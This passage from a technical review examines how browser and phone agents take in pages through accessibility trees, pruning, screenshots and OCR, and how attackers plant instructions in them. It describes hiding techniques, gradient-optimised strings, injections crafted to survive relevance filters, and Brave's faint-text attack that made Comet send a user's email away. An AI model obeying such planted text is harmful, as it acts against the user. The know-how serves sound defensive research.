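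The marks can also mislead a model. BrowserGym calculates its visibility score with a browser function that measures how much of an element's box is inside the window. White text on a white background has a normal box, so BrowserGym would label it "visible". A model that had learned to distrust unlabelled text would then have a reason to trust the hidden text. A genuine returns policy further down the page would lack the label until the agent scrolled to it.

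### Text that screen-reader users need

Browsers can't solve this by deleting everything a sighted person can't see, because blind users depend on some of that text. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives a standard style for text meant only for screen readers, which shrinks the element to one pixel by one pixel and moves it 10,000 pixels to the left. Web developers use it for text such as a heading that the layout makes obvious to a sighted person.

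Khodayari and colleagues' list of hiding techniques also includes both tricks, the tiny element and the far-off position. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found also used off-screen positioning. A filter that checks only size and position can't distinguish the helpful heading from the scam. Chromium keeps even zero-size nodes because exposing them helps screen-reader users.

An agent's developer has more freedom than a browser maker, because the developer can filter the model's copy of the tree without changing what a screen reader receives. But the agent still needs many of the labels that a screen reader uses. If a filter removed every `aria-label`, a button that shows only a picture of a bin would lose its name, and the agent might have no indication that the button deletes something. To replace the label with a neutral description, the filter would need a screenshot or some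 other source for the button's meaning.

### Optimised text in the tree

None of these filters removes text based on its meaning. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested whether text in the tree could control an agent without being a normal instruction. They used BrowserGym with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and searched for strings that would make the model produce one particular action.

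The search is a method called *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*. The prompt consists of text before the attacker's string, the string *t* itself, and text after it. The researchers choose a target output *y*, such as a click on a certain advertisement, and look for the *t* that minimises

L(*t*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *beforeᵢ*, *t*, *afterᵢ*).

Each *i* is a different user request, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the target output. A lower L means the model is more likely to take the attacker's action across all the requests. The program starts with a string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower L most. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best string and repeats. The result can look like gibberish to a person.

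Johnson and colleagues optimised one string for each of five real websites, using 25 requests per site, and tested each string on 200 requests. They counted a test as a success if the model's response triggered the chosen action. The lowest success rate was 0.83, for a string that made the agent click a banner on a brewery-tour site. The string for a chess site was meant to make the agent declare the task impossible. The site's owners could use such a string to stop people cheating with agents.

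When the string failed, the model more often carried out the user's request correctly if it had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. In other failures, the model began by explaining its reasoning, as BrowserGym's prompt suggests, and didn't produce the target output.

Results were weaker when one string had to work across websites. The researchers optimised a string on eight login pages and tried it on eleven others, where it made the agent leak the username or password on six and both on three. In their scenario, a malicious browser extension inserts the string. An extension that can rewrite a login page could probably steal the password without an agent's help, so the attack may add little to the existing threat.

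The experiment is better evidence about the model than about the tree's filters. To build the prompts for the search, the researchers inserted the string at a point an attacker might control, in page text that had already passed through the filters. They suggest hiding the string in a web address, in transparent text or in an element hidden with CSS. Playwright includes link addresses, and browsers keep transparent text in the tree, but they would omit an element with `display:none` unless a label referred to it.

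The attack also needs *white-box* access, meaning that the attacker can run the model and compute its gradients. Companies that offer closed models don't give outsiders that access. Johnson and colleagues' strings failed on Llama-2 and Mistral models of similar size. They note from earlier work that optimising on several models at once can produce strings that transfer better, but they didn't test this on web agents. The 0.83 figure shows that a short string in the tree can override most requests to a small model whose weights are public, but it doesn't estimate the risk to a current commercial agent. Attackers have the access they need to run the same search against any agent built on an open model.

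### Which current agents use the tree

An attack through the accessibility tree matters only if the agent reads the tree, and companies don't always make clear whether it does. Claude in Chrome can use an element tree, page text or screenshots. Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 and inferred from its trouble with small calendar cells that it worked from screenshots, though this evidence is indirect and covers only one early version.

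Some researchers have moved away from accessibility trees because the trees are unreliable outside the web. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026), a benchmark covering six platforms, supports trees, screenshots or both, but its experiments used only screenshots because some applications provide an incomplete tree or none. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people, so a strong agent can now do much of this work without a tree.

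Text still seems to help on websites. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same models, agents given only screenshots passed 21 to 51 percentage points fewer unmodified tasks than agents given the DOM as text. The two groups also ran on different agent software, so the input format may explain only part of the gap, and DOM text isn't quite the same as an accessibility tree. But the gap is large enough to give developers a strong reason to keep some form of page text.

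Many agents can switch between screenshots and the accessibility tree during a task. An instruction in a button's `aria-label` doesn't appear in a screenshot, but it reaches the model if the agent then requests the tree to find the button's reference number. A log that contains only screenshots won't include the instruction.

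## Pruning the page before the model reads it

An accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML behind it, but the tree of a busy page can still be tens of thousands of tokens long. Many agents therefore *prune* the tree, removing parts of it before the model reads it. They use fixed rules, a small model trained to rank elements, or a language model that picks out the lines relevant to the user's request.

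Pruning matters for security because it can remove visible text. The weakest attacker can place text only in an ordinary visible comment, and nearly all the conversions described so far preserve such comments. A pruner can remove the comment, but it can also remove information the agent may need, such as a price.

### Fixed rules

Accessibility trees repeat themselves. A link named "Careers" often contains a text node that also reads "Careers". Hajimiri and colleagues remove such repeats with a short rule, which they describe in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026). The input is a BrowserGym tree, and the output is the same tree with fewer text nodes. For each text node, the program does the following:

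1. It ignores icon characters, which usually show up as blanks, in the node's text and its parent's name.
2. If no text is left, it deletes the node.
3. If the parent is a heading, a paragraph or one of a few other prose elements, it keeps the node.
4. Otherwise, it deletes the node if the parent's name contains the same text word for word.

Here is the lamp page again, with line numbers. The shop now prints its clearance notice as text, and two visitors have left comments (lines 8 and 9).

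```
1  heading "Desk lamp"
2    StaticText "Desk lamp"
3  StaticText "Clearance: no returns"
4  button "Add desk lamp to basket"
5    StaticText "Add desk lamp to basket"
6  link "Careers"
7    StaticText "Careers"
8  StaticText "The harbour clock is green."
9  StaticText "This desk lamp comes with two bulbs."
```

The rule deletes lines 5 and 7 and keeps everything else, including both comments.

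Hajimiri and colleagues tested the rule on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps per task, the rule cut token use by 6% to 17%, depending on the site. Changes in success rate ranged from −0.2 to +2.9 percentage points. The researchers didn't test security, and there is little reason to expect an effect, since the rule deletes only text that the model also receives elsewhere.

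However, the rule can delete evidence. Suppose a button shows "Buy" but has the accessible name "Buy with monthly insurance". Because the name contains "Buy", the rule deletes the text node, which was the only sign in the tree that the user saw a shorter label.

An earlier agent, *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), merges duplicate labels in a similar way and converts tables and lists to Markdown. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) reuses its pruning method. AgentOccam also removes the scroll action and gives the model the whole page, because agents tended to scroll aimlessly. As a result, an attacker's sentence at the bottom of a page reaches the model without any scrolling. Including the whole page roughly doubled the average observation on WebArena, from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens, and the simplified format reduced it only to 2,891.

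AgentOccam also prunes its record of earlier pages. The model selects the nodes that matter, and the program keeps those nodes along with their ancestors, siblings and descendants. If the model selects one comment in a thread, the neighbouring comments can stay in its input for later steps.

A much stricter rule keeps only the controls. agent-browser, a command-line tool for agents, has an option to list only interactive elements such as buttons, inputs and links. On the lamp page, that would leave the basket button and the careers link. It would remove the clearance notice and both comments, regardless of how the comments were worded. The list still keeps the names of controls, including any text in an `aria-label` and the text of any link a visitor can post.

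This kind of filter misses buttons built out of plain containers, which many sites use. To catch them, agent-browser has an option that also lists elements with a pointer-shaped cursor, a click handler or a place in the keyboard's tab order. Anyone who controls the markup could give a paragraph one of these properties to get it onto the list.

Browser Use, a popular Python library, converts the DOM into numbered elements and discards the visual layout, according to TinyFish. The library's source code also turns on a filter by default that removes elements hidden behind others. This helps against hidden text, because covering the text was the second most common technique in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. The filter can't catch white text on a white background if nothing covers it.

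### A trained ranker

Fixed rules prune a page the same way for every request. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MindAct, a pruner that depends on the task. Simple heuristics first cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580, and a small language model with 86 million parameters then ranks the rest.

The ranker's input is a pair. The query *q* combines the user's task with the agent's previous actions. The element description *e* combines an element's tag, text and main attributes with the text of its parent and children. The output is a score *s*(*q*, *e*). During training, the label *y* is 1 for the element that a human demonstrator used at that step and 0 for other elements sampled at random from the page. Training minimises

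L = −[*y* log σ(*s*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*))],

where σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. When the agent runs, the program scores every element and keeps the top 50 with their neighbours. A larger model then chooses among them in groups of up to five, with "none of these" as an extra option, until one element is left or it has rejected them all.

MindAct's ranker included the correct element in its top 50 in only 85% to 89% of cases. In the rest, the larger model could not complete the step correctly because the ranker had removed the element it needed. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that the ranker significantly reduced performance in the paper's experiments on the same benchmark.

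The training objective also suits warnings poorly. Users don't click on the "no returns" notice, so it can appear in training only as an example of what to discard. It reaches the larger model only if it scores well anyway or sits beside a chosen element.

A ranker is harder to hijack than a chatbot because it outputs only a score, but it still has to process all the untrusted text. *Towards Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimates that MindAct's ranker reads between one and three times as many tokens as the page's HTML contains. A comment that repeats the words of a likely request could score well. Deng and colleagues released their trained models, so an attacker could test different wordings in private.

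Zhang, Chen and colleagues replace the ranker in their system, Prune4Web, with a scoring program that a language model writes for the task. If the model writes the program without reading the page, instructions on the page can't influence how it writes the program, but text on the page can still match whatever the program scores highly.

### A language model as selector

FocusAgent, which Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) present in *FocusAgent*, asks a small general-purpose language model which lines to keep. At each step, it works as follows:

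1. A program numbers every line of the accessibility tree.
2. The selector model receives the user's goal and the numbered tree. Its prompt tells it to keep any line it is unsure about.
3. The selector writes out its reasoning and returns a list of line ranges.
4. The program copies those lines and replaces each gap with a note of how many lines it removed.
5. The agent's main model receives the shortened tree and chooses an action.

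If the user asks for the desk lamp to be put in the basket, the selector could return `[(1, 2), (4, 5), (9, 9)]` for the page above. The main model would then receive this:

```
heading "Desk lamp"
  StaticText "Desk lamp"
... pruned 1 line ...
button "Add desk lamp to basket"
  StaticText "Add desk lamp to basket"
... pruned 3 lines ...
StaticText "This desk lamp comes with two bulbs."
```

In this example, the selector removes the harbour comment because it has nothing to do with lamps. It keeps the comment about bulbs because it mentions the product, though a stranger wrote that one too. It also removes the clearance notice because the request didn't mention returns.

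The example shows why the eight marker sentences are not enough to test a selector. They are about clocks and ferries rather than the task, so a selector might remove most of them and look like an excellent filter. The tester also needs to include sentences about the task.

Kerboua and colleagues tested the method on WebArena and on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the selector:

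| Main model | Benchmark | Tree removed | Success, full tree | Success, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena | 51% | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | WebArena | 59% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena | 50% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 51% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena | 58% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | WebArena | 63% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

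The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 did better with a better selector, completing 53.2% of the WorkArena tasks and 39.6% of the WebArena tasks when GPT-5-mini chose the lines.

Pruning saves money only if the selector is cheap enough. Let *C*ₛ and *C*ₗ be the prices per token of the selector and the main model, and α the fraction of the tree that remains. The selector reads the whole tree and the main model reads the rest, so the method pays for itself when

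*C*ₛ + α*C*ₗ ≤ *C*ₗ, or α ≤ 1 − *C*ₛ/*C*ₗ.

At the prices Kerboua and colleagues used, $0.40 per million tokens for the selector and $2 for the agent's model, the selector has to remove at least 20% of the tree to recover its cost. It also increased the average step time on WorkArena from 2.5 to 10.1 seconds.

### Attack success with and without pruning

Kerboua and colleagues then attacked the agents on 114 forum tasks from WebArena. In the *banner* attack, an image's alternative text contained an instruction to visit a certain address. In the *pop-up* attack, a pop-up window contained a similar instruction, present in the tree but invisible to the user. In the *goal drift* attack, a banner replaced the user's task with another from the same template, such as the same request with a different detail.

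This table gives the attack success rates. The "warned" agents had a prompt that told them to watch out for attacks.

| Attack | Main model | Full tree | Full tree, warned | Pruned tree, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | GPT-4.1 | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Banner | Qwen3-235B | 100% | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| Pop-up | GPT-4.1 | 90.4% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
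| Pop-up | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Pop-up | Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Goal drift | GPT-4.1 | 66.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% |
| Goal drift | Qwen3-235B | 97.4% | 56.1% | 1.0% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the experiment didn't test pruning without the warning. Adding pruning to the warning greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and Qwen. For Claude, the warning alone stopped every attack, but a few got through when pruning was added. These models date from 2025, so the rates for current ones could be very different.

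Kerboua and colleagues added the warning to FocusAgent's own prompt, so the selector may have dropped some injections because they looked like attacks rather than because they were irrelevant.

Pruning also let agents keep working under attack. A guard model that halted the task whenever it detected an attack blocked every attack, but the agent completed none of the attacked tasks. With pruning, GPT-4.1 completed 47.4% of its tasks under the goal drift attack, close to its 51.8% without any attack.

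The pop-ups were an exception. GPT-4.1 completed only 2.0% of its tasks with pruning, even though it almost never obeyed the attacker. The injected text was in the name of the button that closed the pop-up, so the selector removed the button along with the text. The pop-up stayed open and blocked the page. Claude completed 20.2% of the tasks with the warning and the full tree, but only 1.8% with the pruned tree. Either result would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent.

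### Attackers who know about the pruner

These are results on fixed attacks. The goal drift text resembled the user's task, but a program picked it at random from the benchmark's list, and nobody adjusted the wording to get it past the selector. An attacker who knows about the pruner has to achieve two things:

*P*(attack succeeds) = *P*(text kept) × *P*(agent obeys, if the text is kept).

FocusAgent's low rates seem to come mostly from the first factor. Without pruning, the warned GPT-4.1 agent obeyed 73.4% of the pop-ups. If an attacker could get the selector to keep the pop-up text every time, the attack success rate might return to about that level.

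Relevance isn't hard to fake, because someone who posts on a page about lamps can guess that visitors' agents are there to compare or buy lamps, and can write the injection as a fact or condition that matters for the purchase. The experiments also revealed two other weaknesses. When the injected text is attached to a control that the agent needs, the selector must either pass on the injection or remove the control. And the few successful banner attacks happened on pages with little else for the selector to keep, such as an error page or a single opened image.

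An attacker can also write instructions aimed at the selector. The selector reads the whole unfiltered tree, so it is exposed to every injection, and developers choose a small model for the job to save money. The selector returns only line numbers, and the program copies the original lines, so a hijacked selector can't click anything or rewrite the page. But it can pass on the attacker's text and leave out the warning that contradicts it.

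Other defences that looked good against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers defeated one pair of combined defences every time and twelve others with similar ease. These results don't show how often an adaptive attack would beat FocusAgent, but they are a good reason not to assume the rate would be 1%.

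Developers may also turn off pruning for reasons unrelated to security. Kerboua and colleagues cite evidence that stronger models can benefit from fuller input, such as complete HTML, while weaker ones do better with compact input.

### When pruning removes something the agent needed

Kerboua and colleagues looked at WorkArena tasks that an agent completed with the full tree but failed with the pruned one, 15 for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Claude. In more than half, the agent repeated the same actions until it ran out of steps. When the agent had to order an iPad mini, for example, the selector kept the product listing but dropped the "Preview" button that opened the colour and storage options, so the agent scrolled up and down looking for them.

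Claude also failed four tasks about charts that it had solved in a single step with the full tree. The chart values were in image descriptions and `aria-label` attributes, which the selector removed while keeping navigation links. A selector that learned to treat those attributes as untrustworthy would cause this failure more often.

Less aggressive pruning helped in a further experiment. When the program kept the identifier and role of each pruned line and deleted only its text, GPT-4.1's success rate on WorkArena was 53.9%, compared with 53.6% with the full tree. But this shortened the tree by only 22%, so the savings barely cover the cost of running the selector.

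Most of these failures are easy to notice because the agent doesn't finish. A missing warning is harder to notice. If the selector drops "Clearance: no returns", the agent puts the lamp in the basket and reports success, and a benchmark that checks only the basket counts the task as a success. Success rates can therefore make pruning look safer than it is. The note that a line is missing doesn't help much, because a log of the pruned tree doesn't include the deleted words.

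### Selecting by trust

Relevance is an awkward basis for a security filter because attackers can control how relevant their text looks. They have much less control over who wrote it. Kolluri and colleagues' planning system, PRUDENTIA, sorts text by whether it comes from a trusted source, and hides untrusted text even if it is exactly what the user asked about. With both visitors' comments marked as untrusted and the shop's own text as trusted, the lamp page would look something like this:

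```
heading "Desk lamp"
StaticText "Clearance: no returns"
button "Add desk lamp to basket"
StaticText VAR_1 [UNTRUSTED]
StaticText VAR_2 [UNTRUSTED]
```

The planner, the model that chooses actions, can pass the variables `VAR_1` and `VAR_2` to a tool without reading their contents. It can also use a *quarantined* model, which can't take actions, to read the text in a variable and answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable, since anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted too.

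If the planner needs to read the text itself, it can either ask the user to vouch for the text or open the variable, after which its whole context counts as untrusted. Ordinary code then blocks actions such as clicking, typing or opening an address until the user approves them, though the agent can still scroll.

Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on a simulated forum and code-hosting site. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all. Across four models, attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded 15% to 29% of the time on the code-hosting site and 36% to 61% on the forum. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA. Because the injections no longer diverted the planner, PRUDENTIA also completed more of the users' tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site. It completed the same number in the eighth.

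An attacker who knows how the system works gains nothing by rewording the injection, as long as the planner never receives it. This makes the defense much stronger than FocusAgent's. But the WASP tasks suit the method unusually well, because the user always wants to upvote a post or leave a comment, and the agent can do both without reading what anyone wrote. Finding the lamp with the best reviews, by contrast, requires an agent to use the reviews.

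AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and workplace messaging tasks, includes such requests. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the tasks without asking the user for anything, compared with 35.1% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With unlimited approvals, the figures were 80.0% and 72.3%. No attacks succeeded here either, but this assumes that users would spot and refuse a malicious action when asked to approve it. The guarantee also covers only actions, so a false review can still mislead the user.

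Hiding text this way doesn't save tokens. On the banking tasks with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA used an average of 17,441 input tokens, compared with 493 for a simpler agent that also tracked trusted and untrusted data. Much of the increase comes from long instructions about how to use variables, and the provider can reuse most of those tokens from a cache.

A trust filter depends on correct labels. On WASP's simulated sites, the researchers could know which fields visitors write in, but the labels still hid more than visitors' posts. In one example from Kolluri and colleagues, variables replace the site's own name and most of a notice that visitors must log in or register to comment. The agent can still read the "log in" link, but not the words that explain why it needs the link. A trust filter can therefore remove a condition the agent needs to know about, just as a relevance filter can.

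On the open web, software has to work out who wrote each part of a page. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which scripts create or change each element as the page loads, and marks the elements that a third party's script created or changed. In one example, it traces a "Buy Now" button to an advertiser's script, even though the button sits in the shop's own page. This method suits advertisements and embedded widgets. Comments are harder to trace because a shop's own server often sends them in the same HTML as the returns policy, without using a third-party script.

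## Screenshots, text recognition and element labels

A text filter can only infer from markup whether a person could see a sentence. A screenshot removes the need for that inference because the browser has already rendered the page, and a sentence that leaves no trace in the pixels can't reach a model that receives only pixels. Screenshots are therefore the most promising case so far of preprocessing that protects an agent without being designed to.

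The protection is incomplete because a screenshot is a grid of numbers, and some details in it are lost on the user's physical display or are invisible to the human eye.

### What rendering removes and what it keeps

Browsers never paint comments, scripts, `aria-label` values or elements with `display:none`. They do paint text that exactly matches the background colour, but it doesn't change the image. White letters on a white background, for example, leave every pixel with the value it would have had without them, so even perfect text recognition couldn't recover the text. This works only on a flat background, because letters in a single colour will show up somewhere against a photograph or a gradient.

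Rendering also defeats most of the other hiding techniques that Khodayari and colleagues found on real pages. Transparent, clipped, covered and far off-screen text doesn't appear in the screenshot, and one-pixel type leaves at most a smear. Low contrast, the most common technique, is the exception, although the counts don't show how many injections relied on colour alone.

If an attacker makes the text colour a few levels different from the background, the sentence appears in the image again. The image also includes advertisements, pop-ups and lettering inside pictures, so the agent now receives the "no returns" sticker on the lamp, along with anything else people write in the pictures they upload. Pop-ups can also hide text. For example, a cookie banner on top of a returns notice hides the notice from both the user and the agent until one of them closes the banner.

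Screenshots can also make useful information harder to reach. In an example from OpenAI, a parcel's locker number is inside a collapsed section of the page. An agent that works from screenshots has to click to reveal it, whereas `textContent` would return it immediately.

### The eight markers

Here is what happens to the sentences on the test page. The last column applies when a program runs OCR on the screenshot and passes on only the text:

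| Marker | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-comment | lost | lost | lost |
| display:none | lost | lost | lost |
| background-colour | kept | lost | lost |
| aria-label | kept | lost | lost |
| alt-text | kept | lost, unless the image fails to load | same as screenshot |
| image-text | lost | kept, but faint | kept if the OCR program detects it |
| below-the-fold | kept | only after scrolling | only after scrolling |
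| user-comment | kept | kept | kept |

Rendering removes all four markers that require control of the markup. Of the four that an ordinary visitor might be able to plant, it normally removes only the alternative text. It therefore works well against a site owner or advertiser who hides text in the markup, but poorly against somebody who posts a comment or uploads a picture.

The image also contains no record of who wrote each part of the page. A defence that hides untrusted text, such as PRUDENTIA, would need another source for that information.

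### Which agents use only screenshots

UI-TARS, a family of open models from ByteDance, works this way. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, prints the prompt for one version, which has places for the user's instruction, earlier actions and screenshots, but none for page text.

*UI-TARS* (2025) includes examples of the data used to teach the model to read screens. In one example, the task is to describe what changed between two consecutive screenshots, and the sample answer identifies a design program from light grey text at the top of the window. Developers have good reason to want a model that notices pale text, since ordinary software often uses it, but the same skill could help the model read pale text written by an attacker.

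Whether a commercial agent relies on screenshots depends on which tools the developer gives it:

- **Anthropic** gives its screenshot-based tool a zoom function, on by default, that returns part of the screen at full resolution so that the model can read small text. But Anthropic's introductory example adds a command line and a text editor, which would let the agent read a file's text directly.
- **Google** adds the page's address to each screenshot, which gives the agent a narrow text channel. Someone who controls the address can put words in it, and a log of images would miss them.
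- **OpenAI** has one toolset for screenshots and another for page text. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it recommends letting the model write code that operates the interface.

Rendering is a less reliable filter under OpenAI's recommendation. In the browser version of its sample code, the model's scripts can use Playwright's page object and return text as well as images. The instructions call for a screenshot before acting, but a script could also extract the page's text. A paragraph missing from one screenshot could then reach the model at the next step, even though the developer set up the agent to look at screenshots. To reconstruct such a run, a reviewer needs the scripts and their text output as well as the images.

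Anthropic warns that instructions inside images can override the user's, and Google offers optional scanning of screenshots for hidden instructions.

### Turning the image back into text

Some agents convert the screenshot into text before the main model gets it. An OCR program finds regions that look like lettering, identifies the characters in each, and typically returns the text with a bounding box and a confidence score. Other software finds buttons and icons.

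Microsoft's OmniParser combines these steps. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024) explains that the system uses one model to detect icons and another to describe what they do. It needs no HTML. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) adds that OCR runs separately and that OmniParser merges the results for the main model. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, did better on the Mind2Web benchmark with OmniParser's output than with information extracted from HTML.

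Suppose the lamp page has a heart-shaped icon, and someone has added the sentence "The lighthouse is striped" to the photograph in faint lettering. A converter of this kind might produce:

```
[0] text "Desk lamp"
[1] text "Clearance: no returns"
[2] text "The lighthouse is striped."
[3] button "Buy"
[4] icon "save to favourites"
```

After text recognition, the large heading, the small sticker and the almost invisible third sentence all look alike. A model that received the image might have detected that one sentence was unusually faint. OCR programs usually report the size and position of text, but a developer who wants a short list may drop them. The programs often don't report colour.

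The description model inferred the icon's label, "save to favourites", from the picture, and those words appear nowhere on the page. If the heart meant "donate", the main model could choose the wrong button because of the incorrect label. A reviewer would need the converted list to find the error, since the label is in neither the HTML nor the screenshot.

Settings that developers choose for accuracy can affect whether faint text gets into the list. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which uses image generators to simulate how screens respond to an agent's actions, ran OmniParser on Windows screenshots with a confidence threshold of 0.15 and a limit of 500 detections. With a low threshold, OmniParser detects more of the small controls that an agent may need, but it can also include more low-confidence regions. *AutoGUIWorld* also reports the average OCR confidence for each screenshot. A developer who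 logged the confidence for each piece of text would keep some evidence that a sentence had been hard to read.

### Numbered boxes

*Set-of-marks* keeps the image and draws on it. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) writes the model as a function that takes an image *I* and a text prompt *T*ᵢ and returns text *T*ₒ:

*T*ₒ = F(*I*, *T*ᵢ).

The method divides the image *I* into regions, draws a mark on each, and replaces *I* with the marked image *I*ₘ, leaving the text prompt unchanged. The model can then answer "click 3" instead of estimating coordinates. When the method was new, GPT-4V was the only model in the paper's tests that could make good use of the marks.

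The marks leave an instruction visible in the image unless a number happens to cover it. They can also cover a warning, and a small sticker in the corner of a photograph is easy to cover. A reviewer should therefore have both the marked image and the original.

The source of the boxes also matters. Software that finds regions in the pixels can mark only what appears there, but a program that takes the boxes from the DOM or the accessibility tree may draw a number over a transparent button that the user can't see. The model then receives a clear visual sign of something to click where the original screenshot showed nothing.

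### Brave's screenshot attack on Comet

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib), published by Brave in October 2025, demonstrates an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant lets users screenshot a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant followed the instructions using its browser tools.

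The demonstration page showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked only who the author was. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, the assistant followed instructions to look up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and send it to another website.

Chaikin and Sahib inferred that Comet extracted the words from the image and gave them to the model without separating them from the user's question. They suggested that Comet might have used OCR but couldn't confirm it, because Comet's code isn't public. If Comet used OCR, the model may have received ordinary text with no sign that it had been faint, and the developers could have labelled that text as untrusted or discarded it. They couldn't have done this if the model read the image itself, because there would have been no separate text.

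Brave reported the flaw on October 1 and published the details on October 21, with a timeline that lists no fix. Willison wrote that it was unclear whether Perplexity had addressed the problem. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity said it had fixed the hidden-text flaw Brave found in August. The day after the screenshot disclosure, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry in a post on its defences. According to PPC Land, the company did not publish a list of the flaws it had addressed.

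The demonstration shows that the route worked in one product at one time, but not how often it worked or how faint the lettering could be. The route also depended on the user taking a screenshot, which isn't necessary with an agent that takes one at every step.

Brave's team also tested another browser, Fellou, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones. Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page. Even a screenshot that exactly matched the user's view would not have helped against the visible instructions.

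### Hidden text in phone apps

Brave's demonstration gives no success rate. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often text that users miss can redirect agents on Android phones. They added a decoy button to apps, along with text that gave the agent a reason to tap it.

For agents that use screenshots, they exploited two differences between the image and the physical screen:

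- **The camera cutout.** Many phones have a front camera set into the display. An app can draw in that area, and the screenshot includes the drawing, but the camera blocks the user's view of it. The researchers put the decoy button there.
- **Low contrast.** They wrote the misleading text beside the camera in a colour 12 RGB levels from the background. On white, grey text that is 12 levels darker in all three channels has a contrast ratio of about 1.1 to 1, far below the accessibility minimum of 4.5 to 1.

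In one example, the user asks the agent to share a file with a colleague. According to the faint text, the account needs verification first, so the agent taps the decoy instead of sharing the file.

Faint pixels can't reach agents that read only text, so the researchers attacked those agents through the accessibility data. They added tiny transparent controls with misleading labels and changed the labels of real buttons. The study's headline averages therefore combine attacks that depend on screenshots with attacks that don't.

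An automated search used sample tasks to choose and refine the text for each app. The text then stayed the same whatever the user asked for. The most effective texts made false claims about the state of the app, such as that the user had to complete some step before anything else would work. In a comparison using unrefined text, these claims misled agents 42.3% of the time, false shortcuts 21.4% and false recommendations 11.7%.

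The benchmark had 546 tasks across 13 open-source apps. Some came from an existing benchmark, AndroidWorld, and others were rewordings or new tasks. The researchers also included requests the app couldn't fulfil, such as sending a text message from a note-taking app. They excluded the exact test instructions from the search, though some test tasks may have been close paraphrases of ones the search used.

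Li and colleagues tested five agent frameworks with three models: Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and the small Gemma 4 E4B. They left out one combination, AppAgent with Gemma, because it completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks. In the *static* test, they changed the agent's input directly and counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the decoy as its first action. In the *dynamic* test, they ran modified apps on phones or emulators and allowed five steps. They ran each task three times and counted the agent as misled if the attack worked at least twice.

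The average misleading rate was 77.4% in the static test and 67.2% in the dynamic test. Averaging the published results by type of input gives:

| Agent's input | Frameworks | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid, T3A | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Screenshots only | AppAgent | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| Text and screenshots | M3A | 92.0% | 84.4% |

Agents that used screenshots were no safer than those that read text. Having both inputs didn't protect M3A, although a second view could in principle have helped it notice that something was wrong. The table includes only one agent that used both inputs and one that used screenshots alone, which is too few to conclude that combining inputs makes agents easier to mislead. The three text-only frameworks differed more among themselves, with dynamic averages from 46% for DroidBot-GPT to 75% for AutoDroid.

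Text in a screenshot doesn't always affect the agent. Among agents that used screenshots, 63.8% of the cases in which the attack did worse in the real app than in the static test happened because the agent failed to recognise the added content in the image. The attack didn't depend on one model of phone. Its success rate in the static test stayed between 65% and 85% across different camera sizes, shapes and positions.

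In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran AutoDroid with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning effort. On tasks that the apps supported, the dynamic misleading rate rose with each level, from 43.3% to 56.7%, 72.1% and 79.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer may repeatedly return to the false text and treat it as evidence. AutoDroid reads only text, so the result applies to misleading accessibility data and doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to faint lettering. The test also used only one small model.

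### Whether people noticed the text

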